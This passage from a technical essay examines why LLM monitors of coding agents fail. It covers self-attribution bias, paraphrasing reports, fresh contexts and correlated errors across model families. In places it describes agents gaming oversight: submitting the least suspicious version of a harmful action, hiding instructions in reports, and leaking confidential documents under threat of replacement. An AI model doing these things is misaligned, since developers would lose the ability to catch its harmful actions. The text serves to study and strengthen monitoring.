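> The agent changed `export.py`. It says the bug comes from file names with spaces, which split into separate arguments. The new code passes the quoted name to the command line. The agent cites as its reason a comment in `export.py`, which it says a maintainer wrote. It reports that 13 of 14 download tests pass and that `test_symlink` fails. It thinks the failure looks unrelated and the patch should be safe to merge.

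The new version omits the cheerful opening and the first person, and separates what the agent did from what it claims. It keeps every fact that a reviewer could check. The monitor would receive this text with the original line of code and the full test output.

A careless rewrite could do more damage than the bias it was meant to prevent. For example, "The agent fixed the download bug as the maintainer recommended, and all tests pass except one unrelated failure" is shorter and equally neutral in tone, but it presents as facts the agent's claims that the bug is gone, that a maintainer wrote the comment, and that the failing test is unrelated. It also omits the name of the failing test, which the monitor would need to look up the result.

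### Who should do the rewriting

The monitor is a poor choice for rewriting the reports it will judge. Mahbub and Feng's judges became more biased after paraphrasing the rival's answers. A monitor could also form an opinion of an action while rewriting the report and let that opinion affect the wording.

Paraphrasing can also replace the author's style with the rewriter's. In *A Ship of Theseus* (2023), texts that ChatGPT paraphrased repeatedly usually ended up closer in style to ChatGPT than to the original author, while their content stayed closer to the original. If the rewriter belongs to the monitor's family, every report will start to look familiar to the monitor. This might matter little in a comparison between two answers, because both would benefit. But a monitor usually compares a single action with a fixed threshold, so if it favors familiar text, it might become more lenient towards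 everything it reads.

A rewriter from the agent's family is also a poor choice, because it would tend to restore the habits that the developer wanted to hide. A model from a third family, like the Qwen model that restyled the Llama judges' code for Mahbub and Feng, avoids both problems. The developer should then reset the monitor's threshold using rewritten reports, because a threshold chosen on the originals may give a different miss rate.

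An outside rewriter can omit an important detail by mistake, and an attacker could hide an instruction in the agent's report that causes it to leave out evidence the monitor needs. The developer also has to run an open model in-house or send the report to another company's model, which would bring back any confidentiality concern that led it to choose a related monitor.

### Detail and cost

Sun and colleagues found that summaries hid the author much better than paraphrases did, but a summary leaves out details that a monitor may need. Modarres and colleagues gave their paraphraser stricter instructions, which required it to keep every claim, name, number, qualification and expression of uncertainty, and to stay within about 15% of the original length. A developer can enforce some of this with a simple program that rejects a rewrite if any number, file name or command is missing.

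Limiting the agent's freedom of style from the start may be better than paraphrasing its output. In the experiment by Modarres and colleagues, a classifier trained on other prompts identified the author of explanations 85% of the time. Without any paraphrasing, its accuracy was only 36 to 39% on tasks that supplied most of the content, such as rewriting a given passage or combining a set of notes. An agent that fills in a fixed form, with fields for the files it changed, the commands it ran and the tests that failed, would probably reveal less of its style than one that writes a free report. A form needs no second model and avoids losing details in paraphrasing, although the agent may still leave something out.

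Rewriting also adds expense and delay. In Soumik's experiments, an evaluation that used two calls to the judge cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. If a rewrite by a small model costs about $0.001, it would double the cost of an evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Flash but add only about 7% with Claude Sonnet 4. The delay may matter more for a monitor that must approve each action before the agent can continue.

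Some methods don't rewrite the text. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code withholds the agent's prose altogether. This approach needs no rewriter and removes the agent's arguments along with its style, but it would also remove an honest admission, such as the one about the failing test in the report above, unless the monitor received the test output separately.

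## Monitors that share the agent's conversation

When a developer asks an agent to assess its own work with a follow-up question in the same conversation, the monitor has already read the agent's original report, so rewriting the report cannot help. In March 2026, Khullar and colleagues reported that models often rate an action as safer or more correct in the conversation where they took it than in a new one.

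### Three places to put the same patch

The download bug from earlier sections can illustrate the three formats that the team compared. The ratings in these examples are invented.

In the same-turn format, the developer writes, "Fix the download bug, then rate the security risk of your patch from 0 to 10." The model replies with a patch that passes the file name to the command line, and ends its reply with "Risk: 2".

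In the previous-turn format, the developer writes only "Fix the download bug", and the model replies with the patch. The developer then writes, "Now rate the security risk of the above patch from 0 to 10", and the model answers "Risk: 3".

In the fresh-context format, the developer starts a new conversation with a message that begins, "Here is a proposed patch for the bug below. Rate its security risk from 0 to 10." The bug report and the patch follow, and the model answers "Risk: 8".

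The team also had the model rate both actions it had produced itself (on-policy) and actions from another source (off-policy). To test the previous-turn format off-policy, they inserted a patch from another source into the conversation as though the rating model had written it.

Khullar and colleagues report results for ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest of them from 2025. There were four main tasks:

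| Task | Action | Who produced it | What the model rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | A patch for a real bug report from SWE-bench, a public collection with tests | The rating model | Correctness |
| Code risk | A patch that follows an unsafe comment planted in the code | The rating model | Security risk, or whether to approve the patch |
| Computer use | A response to one of 200 situations, half of them phishing or scam emails | Fixed in advance | Risk |
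| Office email | Forwarding confidential documents to an outsider while under threat of replacement | The rating model | Risk |

### Lower accuracy and more approvals

The AUROC for code correctness fell from 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a fresh context to 0.92 when it did so in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Ratings of faulty patches rose more than ratings of sound ones, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

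The paper also gives 0.99 as the off-policy AUROC for both the same-turn and the previous-turn format. This second comparison keeps the format the same but uses a patch from another model. According to the caption of the figure with these results, GPT-5 rated its own patches in the on-policy test, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the off-policy test. The second comparison therefore changes the rater as well as the rater's relation to the author. The first comparison is cleaner evidence because it changes only the format.

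In one of the code-risk settings, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted comment. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real disclosure of documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

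An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a smaller shift for phishing. After the experimenters forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

### Telling the model who wrote the patch

Khullar and colleagues also showed models the insecure patches in a fresh context and changed only the stated author. They told the model that it had written the patch, told it that a different model had, or named no author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Deleting only the words "you wrote this" from a follow-up question is therefore unlikely to help much.

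Other experiments found that stated authorship can affect how often a model changes an answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then let it reconsider, in most cases after advice from a fictional second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When they told Gemma that the first answer came from another model, hiding it made little difference, with Gemma changing the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

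The two results are compatible. Khullar's team told the model that it had written a patch in the user's message, where the model had no strong tendency to defend it. Kumaran's team told the model that it had not written an answer it would otherwise have treated as its own. A statement about authorship may be able to remove the bias in a shared conversation even if it is too weak to create the bias in a fresh context. Khullar's test of stated authorship does not cover whether such a statement can remove the bias.

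Wording can also matter when the question is about a model's general conduct. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. The predictions about a generic agent were at least as accurate as those about themselves.

### Why a model favours its own actions most

Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and one another's patches, and measured how much the ratings for each pair of rater and author changed between a fresh context and a shared conversation. The largest changes were mostly in models' ratings of their own patches. If the follow-up question simply invited higher marks, ratings of other models' patches should have shown similar increases.

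The team infers that models somehow recognise their own work. Stated authorship may also have influenced the results, because the appendix describes the rating model in these tests as "told" that a different model had produced the output. If the prompts did say this, it may have weakened the bias in the other cells, as it did in Kumaran's experiment. A test that states no author in any cell would settle this.

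The bias also appeared in some off-policy tests. In the computer-use task, models gave lower risk ratings to actions presented as their own, even though the experimenters had written those actions in advance. On essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models were on average harsher when the essays were presented as their own. Gemma 3 27B rated such essays 2.42 points less favourably, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rated them 0.74 points more favourably.

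In the discussion of Khullar and colleagues' forum post, one reader asked whether a monitor also treats its own actions more leniently than another model's. The reader proposed a calculation that allows for differences in the models' strictness and in the quality of their code. If S(A, B) is the average suspicion that model A assigns to B's actions, the leniency towards own actions is

½ [S(A, B) + S(B, A)] − ½ [S(A, A) + S(B, B)]

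Each model appears once as judge and once as author in each half, so these differences cancel. Suppose A gives its own actions 3 and B's actions 5, while B gives its own actions 4 and A's actions 4. The first half is 4.5 and the second is 3.5, so the leniency is one point.

The team used its grids instead of this calculation and saw little leniency towards a model's own code in a fresh context. The reader concluded from the previous-turn grid that models go easier on themselves in that format. For a developer who uses one model as both agent and monitor, sharing the conversation may therefore do more harm than sharing the model, at least when the monitor rates single patches. The grids are only weak evidence that a fresh context removes all favouritism, because the correctness ratings barely differed between authors.

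### A threshold set on stored examples

A developer might want a coding agent to rate the risk of each patch one turn after writing it and block any patch rated 5 or higher. To test this, the developer takes 100 dangerous archived patches that other models wrote and inserts each one into a conversation as the agent's previous turn. The agent rates 80 of them 7 or higher, 16 at 5 or 6, and 4 below 5. The miss rate is 4%, and the developer deploys the monitor.

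The agent now rates patches that it has just written. Suppose it gives its own dangerous patches two points less than it would give the same patches from another author. Patches that would have received 5 or 6 now receive 3 or 4 and pass, so the miss rate rises to 20%:

| Rating in the stored test | Share of dangerous patches | Rating of the agent's own patches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | 80% | 5 or higher | Blocked in both cases |
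| 5 or 6 | 16% | 3 or 4 | Blocked only in the test |
| Below 5 | 4% | Below 3 | Missed in both cases |

The test used the same model, question and format as the deployed monitor, and differed only in who had written the patches. After deployment, the developer would see fewer alerts than expected and might conclude that the agent was behaving better. Lowering the threshold to 3 would return the miss rate to its tested level if every dangerous patch's rating fell by exactly two points, but it would also block more harmless patches. It would still miss a disclosure whose rating had fallen from 9 to 0.

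Khullar and colleagues therefore advise developers whose monitors share the agent's conversation not to rely mainly on off-policy tests. They cite studies of confessions, in which a model reports on its own conduct after answering, as work that avoids such tests. A developer can run an on-policy check by having the agent rate each action in its own conversation and again in a fresh context. The average difference between the two ratings estimates the bias, even if the developer doesn't know which actions were dangerous. To estimate the miss rate as well, the developer needs bad actions taken by the agent itself. Khullar's team obtained these by planting comments.

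### Short tasks and missing refusals

The tasks were short and the prompts simple. The team did not test sessions with many turns or those in which software replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. An agent may identify less with a folder deletion it made 200 steps ago than with a patch it has just written. But a long conversation also contains more of the agent's arguments for what it did. The experiments also included few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action without the experimenters' encouragement.

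In some computer-use tests, a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, or replaced it with a safer one. The team left these cases out of its calculations. This could make models look more lenient than they are, because the excluded cases may be the ones in which the model saw the danger most clearly.

The same forum reader also questioned whether the correctness ratings carried much information, because almost every rater gave GPT-5's patches lower marks than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. Such marks are hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.99 unless GPT-5 did write worse patches for these issues. The comparison between formats does not depend on how informative the ratings are, but the exact size of the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 might.

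### The self-correction blind spot

Models also correct other people's errors more readily than their own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the error was that 1 + 1 equals 3. The model corrected the 3 when it came from the user, but ended its turn without comment when the 3 appeared as its own answer.

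The measure compares how often a model still reaches the right answer in the two positions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately.

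These errors were off-policy, yet the effect was large, whereas Khullar's off-policy effects were mostly weak. The results probably differ because Tsui's models were continuing their own reply and had not been asked to check it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, in which assistants rarely correct themselves. Further training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced it by 76.0%. A monitor is always asked to check, so it should avoid the part of the blind spot that comes from never starting a check.

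Explicitly asking a model to check its reasoning does not remove the problem entirely. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. They then repeated the step verbatim in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these positions significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when it also appeared in the memory block.

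Repetition alone had little effect. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate by only 6.7 points. Warning Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors did not help either, and lowered the rate from 16.7% to 3.3%. These results agree with Khullar's finding that the position of a text can matter more than a statement about it.

The experiment measured whether the model named the error. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false step, and moving the step had little effect on their final answers. But a monitor that stays silent about an error has failed, because the developer learns of a fault only if the monitor flags it. For each combination, Chen and colleagues chose 30 problems in which the model had not corrected the error unprompted, so the gains on ordinary work would probably be smaller.

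### Moving the action to a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript and the action into a new context before asking for a rating. The monitor then has to process the copied text from the beginning, so the developer can't reuse the computation saved from the agent's conversation.

The computation a monitor needs depends on how much it reads and how often. If an agent takes 100 actions and each adds 500 tokens, the transcript reaches 50,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript after every action processes about 2.5 million tokens. If each new prompt begins with the same text as the last, the monitor can avoid most of this by saving its computation between checks, so that it processes the transcript about once, as the agent did. A monitor that receives only the latest patch and the bug report reads even less, but it may miss a danger that depends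 on an earlier step.

A new context protects the monitor only if the copied text does not instruct it to treat claims as true. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen accepted a false claim from the memory block in 3.3% of cases by default and in 70% when instructed to treat the memory as true. An agent's transcript can contain a similar instruction, written by the agent or by an attacker. The developer should label the transcript as material to inspect and put the monitor's instructions outside it.

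Direct evidence that a fresh session finds more errors is thin. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, then added five errors to each. A review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, where F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. A second review in the original session scored significantly worse, at 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to show a difference.

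An earlier version of the study also reported an advantage over the single review. Song withdrew that claim after excluding one set of unverifiable results and testing all the remaining runs together. The study also used inserted errors rather than mistakes Claude had made itself. If self-attribution bias is strongest for a model's own actions, this test would understate the benefit of a fresh session.

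A model may also gain little from reviewing its own work because it has already checked that work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a second pass by the same model helped Codex GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7. Claude had spent 86.2 seconds per task on its first attempt, versus 38.5 for Codex, and may already have removed most of the errors that a reviewer could find.

Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct some of the rest, and a fresh context cannot supply that knowledge.

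## Errors shared across models and developers

Models from different companies can have the same gaps in knowledge, so a monitor from another company may not supply what the agent lacks. How much it adds depends on how often the two models fail on the same cases.

### The chance that two monitors both miss

Suppose two monitors review the same set of dangerous actions. The first misses a share *p*₁ of them and the second a share *p*₂. Let X₁ be 1 when the first monitor misses an action and 0 when it catches it, and define X₂ in the same way for the second. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the chance that both miss. The covariance of X₁ and X₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or P(both miss) − *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging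 gives

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two monitors each miss 10% of the actions they should flag, and their misses have correlation ρ, then both miss a fraction 0.01 + 0.09ρ of those actions. That is 1% if the monitors are independent (ρ = 0) and 5.5% if ρ = 0.5. The second monitor therefore catches nine out of ten of the actions the first misses when ρ = 0, but fewer than half when ρ = 0.5.

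When two monitors have different miss rates, their errors can overlap as much as possible and still be only moderately correlated. If one monitor misses 10% of cases and the other misses 2%, at most 2% of cases can be missed by both, so the correlation between their misses (ρ) cannot exceed about 0.43. At that value, the weaker monitor catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

The formula also applies to an agent and its monitor. Suppose every task has a tempting but unsafe solution, and the agent and the monitor would each overlook the danger in 10% of tasks. With ρ = 0.5, the monitor approves 55% of the unsafe patches that the agent submits, because those come from the tasks in which the agent overlooked the danger. A test on unsafe patches for all the tasks would show a miss rate of 10%.

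### Error consistency and CAPA

To compare two models, a researcher can count how often both are right or both are wrong. This count is misleading on its own, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Error consistency, which Geirhos's team introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

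error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions, and are either both right or both wrong on 80% of questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. When two models are equally accurate, as here, error consistency equals ρ.

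On a question with several options, two models can be wrong in different ways, and error consistency counts this as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency, but replaces both kinds of agreement:

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) · *p*₂(*o*)

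chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) · average of 1/(*n* − 1)

Here *p*₁(*o*) is the probability the first model assigns to option *o*, and the sum is over all of a question's options. *a*₁ is the average probability the first model assigns to the correct option, and *n* is the number of options. The observed agreement is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities.

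In the example above, the two models are both right on 70% of questions and both wrong on 10%. Suppose the questions have four options, each model puts all its probability on one option, and the two models give the same wrong answer on half of the questions they both get wrong. Observed agreement is then 0.75, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, and CAPA is 0.28. If all their joint mistakes were identical, CAPA would be 0.42.

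CAPA uses probabilities, so it doesn't treat near-ties as firm disagreements. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, their top choices differ but their probabilities are almost the same. However, using probabilities also makes CAPA depend on confidence. Two identical models have a CAPA of 0 if they give the right one of two options a probability of 0.8 on every question, but a CAPA of 1 if they always give one option a probability of 1 and are right 80% of the time.

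### Higher marks for similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult problems in 14 subjects. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

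Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is expected because the judges were fairly capable and accurate models resemble one another. After the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was statistically significant for each. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version (41% versus 51%).

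Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and compare it to recruiters' preference for applicants like themselves. A judge with no such preference could produce the same result, because without an answer key it will mark as right any answer that repeats its own mistake. Researchers could measure how much of the effect comes from shared mistakes by comparing the judge's marks for wrong answers it would have given itself with its marks for other wrong answers. Either way, a monitor from another company could overrate an agent that resembles it.

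The team also examined 130 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher among more accurate models. More capable models may also be more confident, which would raise CAPA by itself. The researchers still saw the same trend with other measures of similarity, though less clearly.

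### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models with a simpler measure. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. The data came from the Hugging Face leaderboard and Stanford's Helm leaderboard. The last three rows of the table come from their regression, which estimates how much each factor adds when the others stay the same.

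| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Added if both models come from one company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Added if both share a base architecture | no data | 7.6 points |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

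On Helm, which includes many commercial models, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared company in how often models agreed on wrong answers. On these figures, a developer who replaces a strong monitor with an equally strong one from a competitor would reduce that agreement by only about two percentage points. Among the open models on Hugging Face, a shared company and a shared architecture each mattered more than accuracy.

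A few pairs of models made almost identical errors for no known reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues found no public statement connecting the two models. A developer who chose one to check the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost no independence.

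Both teams found that accurate models make more similar mistakes, but the findings are not fully independent because both used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. The baseline in Kim's measure is also too low, because it assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, while exam writers try to include at least one that is tempting. If one wrong option attracts 70% of mistaken models and two others attract 15% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong would pick the same option 53.5% of the time. Much of the 60% agreement on Helm could therefore come from tempting options that mislead models of every kind.

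### Why judges overrate weaker models

Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models. On Helm, they used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted another model's answer as right whenever it matched the judge's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. They often overrated weaker models from their own company the most.

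Two kinds of mistake produce this pattern. The judge gives undeserved credit when both models choose the same wrong answer, and withholds deserved credit when the other model is right and the judge is wrong. So

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions. A weaker model is right on 60%, including 5% on which the judge is wrong, so both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge gives undeserved credit on 9% of questions and withholds deserved credit on 5%. It therefore estimates the model's accuracy at 64% instead of 60%. A stronger model might be right on 90%, including 14% on which the judge is wrong, so both are wrong on 6%. If they again give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge gives undeserved credit on 3.6% of questions and withholds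 deserved credit on 14%. It therefore estimates the model's accuracy at 79.6% instead of 90%.

The judge never learns who gave an answer, so favouritism plays no part in this calculation. A monitor that solves the agent's task itself and compares results would behave the same way. However, the judges in this test never read the other models' reasoning, and a monitor that does might notice that its own answer was wrong.

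### Forecasts and estimates

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured shared errors in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The error is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise".

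The figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcomes. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two models forecast at random, independently of each other and of the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and each model's forecasts have a variance of 0.0625. Both models' errors include the variance of the outcomes, so their correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80, even though the forecasts are unrelated. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved as yes and as no would remove this effect.

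Spiro also compares the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if the studies of people calculated errors in the same way. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is more reliable evidence of shared error.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem better. Fifteen small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and the researchers measured each estimate's distance from the truth in powers of ten. Models that always guess middling numbers will overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which makes their errors look alike. After the researchers removed this trend and limited the influence of extreme cases, the average errors of two models still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.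 Errors were not detectably more alike within model families than across them, but 15 models include few related pairs, so the study could have missed a small difference.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* and the estimation study measure the size of errors, but a monitor either catches an action or misses it. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports a correlation closer to ρ because it scores each answer as right or wrong. Five models answered 500 everyday calculation problems, and the correlation between two models' scores ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. If two monitors each missed 10% of dangerous actions and their misses had a correlation in that range, between 4.4% and 6.9% of dangerous actions would get past both.

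### Independently written programs

Long before language models existed, engineers asked whether programmers working separately make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write a program for the same task without consulting one another, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each version on one million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input much more often than they would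 have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of the 27 failed. In a questionnaire, the students named similar parts of the task as the hardest.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents running 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents produced 48 programs that passed a first check. On 429 of the million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together, compared with 115 inputs expected by chance.

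Most of the faulty programs shared a mistake in geometry. The task asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a triangle with an angle wider than 90 degrees. Programs from different companies' systems made this mistake. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system.

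The geometric mistake probably explains most of the 429 joint failures, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. In each of the three programming languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs, and nearly all of these must be the same inputs across languages. The experiment therefore gives one clear example of an error shared across developers. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first check failed on any input. A Codex reviewer might have caught the mistake in the other programs, but nobody could have known this from the company's name.

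Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, and the researchers checked whether two imperfect programs for the same problem failed the same tests. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, chance alone would produce two shared failures on average. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual overlap exceeds the overlap expected by chance. It averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

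For a problem with *T* tests, this score equals the correlation between the two programs' failures multiplied by √(*T* − 1). The average of 2.04 with ten ordinary tests per problem therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68, and the average of 3.39 with about 20 edge cases corresponds to roughly 0.77. Failures overlapped somewhat more on edge cases, but most of the rise in the score comes from the larger number of tests.

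On ordinary tests, the correlation between programs' errors was only about 0.12 lower when the programs came from different models than when they came from the same model. Which two models were paired mattered more. The correlation was about 0.27 between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 0.80 between Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, and the models in each pair come from different developers. If two monitors each missed 10% of dangerous actions, about 3.4% of dangerous actions would get past both at a correlation of 0.27, and about 8.2% at 0.80.

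### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models that are not otherwise similar may fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose 80% of dangerous actions are easy to spot and 20% are hard. Each of two monitors misses 2% of the easy ones and 42% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both monitors will miss about 3.6% of all dangerous actions, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of 0.28 between their misses.

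A developer estimating how many dangerous actions will get past both monitors has no reason to correct for case difficulty, because a missed action is just as harmful whether it was hard to detect or the monitors share a quirk. The cause matters when the developer wants to replace one of the monitors with a better one. A replacement should help if the shared errors come from a similarity between those two particular models, but one of similar ability will do no better if the errors come from difficult cases.

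*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses all the other models to estimate how often a given pair's wrong answers to a question would coincide. It counts only agreement beyond that level as similarity between the pair. This also accounts for tempting wrong options, which Kim's baseline does not. In a rougher check, Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain why more accurate models looked more alike.

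Mistakes in the answer key could explain this finding. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong, and all of these models agree. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the key marks the wrong option as correct on 50 of them. Two strong models each know the correct answer to 95% of the questions, two weak models each know 60%, and all real mistakes are random. Among the questions where both models in a pair are marked wrong, the strong pair would give the same answer about 91% of the time and the weak pair about 37%. The strong models' errors would seem much more alike, even though their real mistakes are unrelated.

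The programming results give some reason to take this seriously. Nogueira and colleagues checked their tests against several human-written solutions. In their data, the stronger models had less in common with other models, the opposite of what Goel's and Kim's teams found. Different tasks and models could also explain the difference. Even executable tests can be wrong about what counts as an error. Ron's team traced some Gemini failures to an ambiguous sentence in the missile specification, where a reasonable reading gave a different result from the reference program in very close cases.

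### From exam questions to agents' actions

None of these experiments tested models as monitors of an agent. The best-known figure, 60% on Helm, is the least useful for assessing monitors because it measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at once. Two monitors that miss the same dangerous action always give the same wrong verdict, because both approve it. A developer therefore needs to know how correlated their misses are. Error consistency can be used for this, and CAPA reduces to it when verdicts are binary and no probabilities are available.

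Checking is also a different task from answering. A model that would have written an unsafe line of code itself may still notice the danger when asked whether a user could misuse the patch. OpenAI's code reviewer finds real bugs in code from the same underlying model, so a model can catch in review some of what it missed while writing. Shared errors are more likely to go unnoticed in review when they come from a false belief, such as the belief that quotation marks make any file name safe, than when they come from a lapse of attention. Exam questions mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the error correlations measured on them may be too high for careless bugs but about right for misconceptions.

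The correlation could be higher than in any of these tests if an agent tries to get a harmful action approved. The agent can draft several versions of the action and submit the one it finds least suspicious, whereas exam writers do not choose questions to fool a particular model. A monitor that judges danger in much the same way will also tend to find that version harmless, even if another company built the monitor.

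## Shared training data and inherited models

In Kim's data, the wrong answers of Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 almost always matched. The two models may have a common origin that neither company has made public. A model's brand name doesn't show whose weights or answers were used to build it.

### Four links between a monitor and an agent

A monitor and an agent from different companies may share a base model, which is the model before it is trained as an assistant. Molmo contains a version of Qwen, for example, so a Molmo monitor would be related to a Qwen agent.

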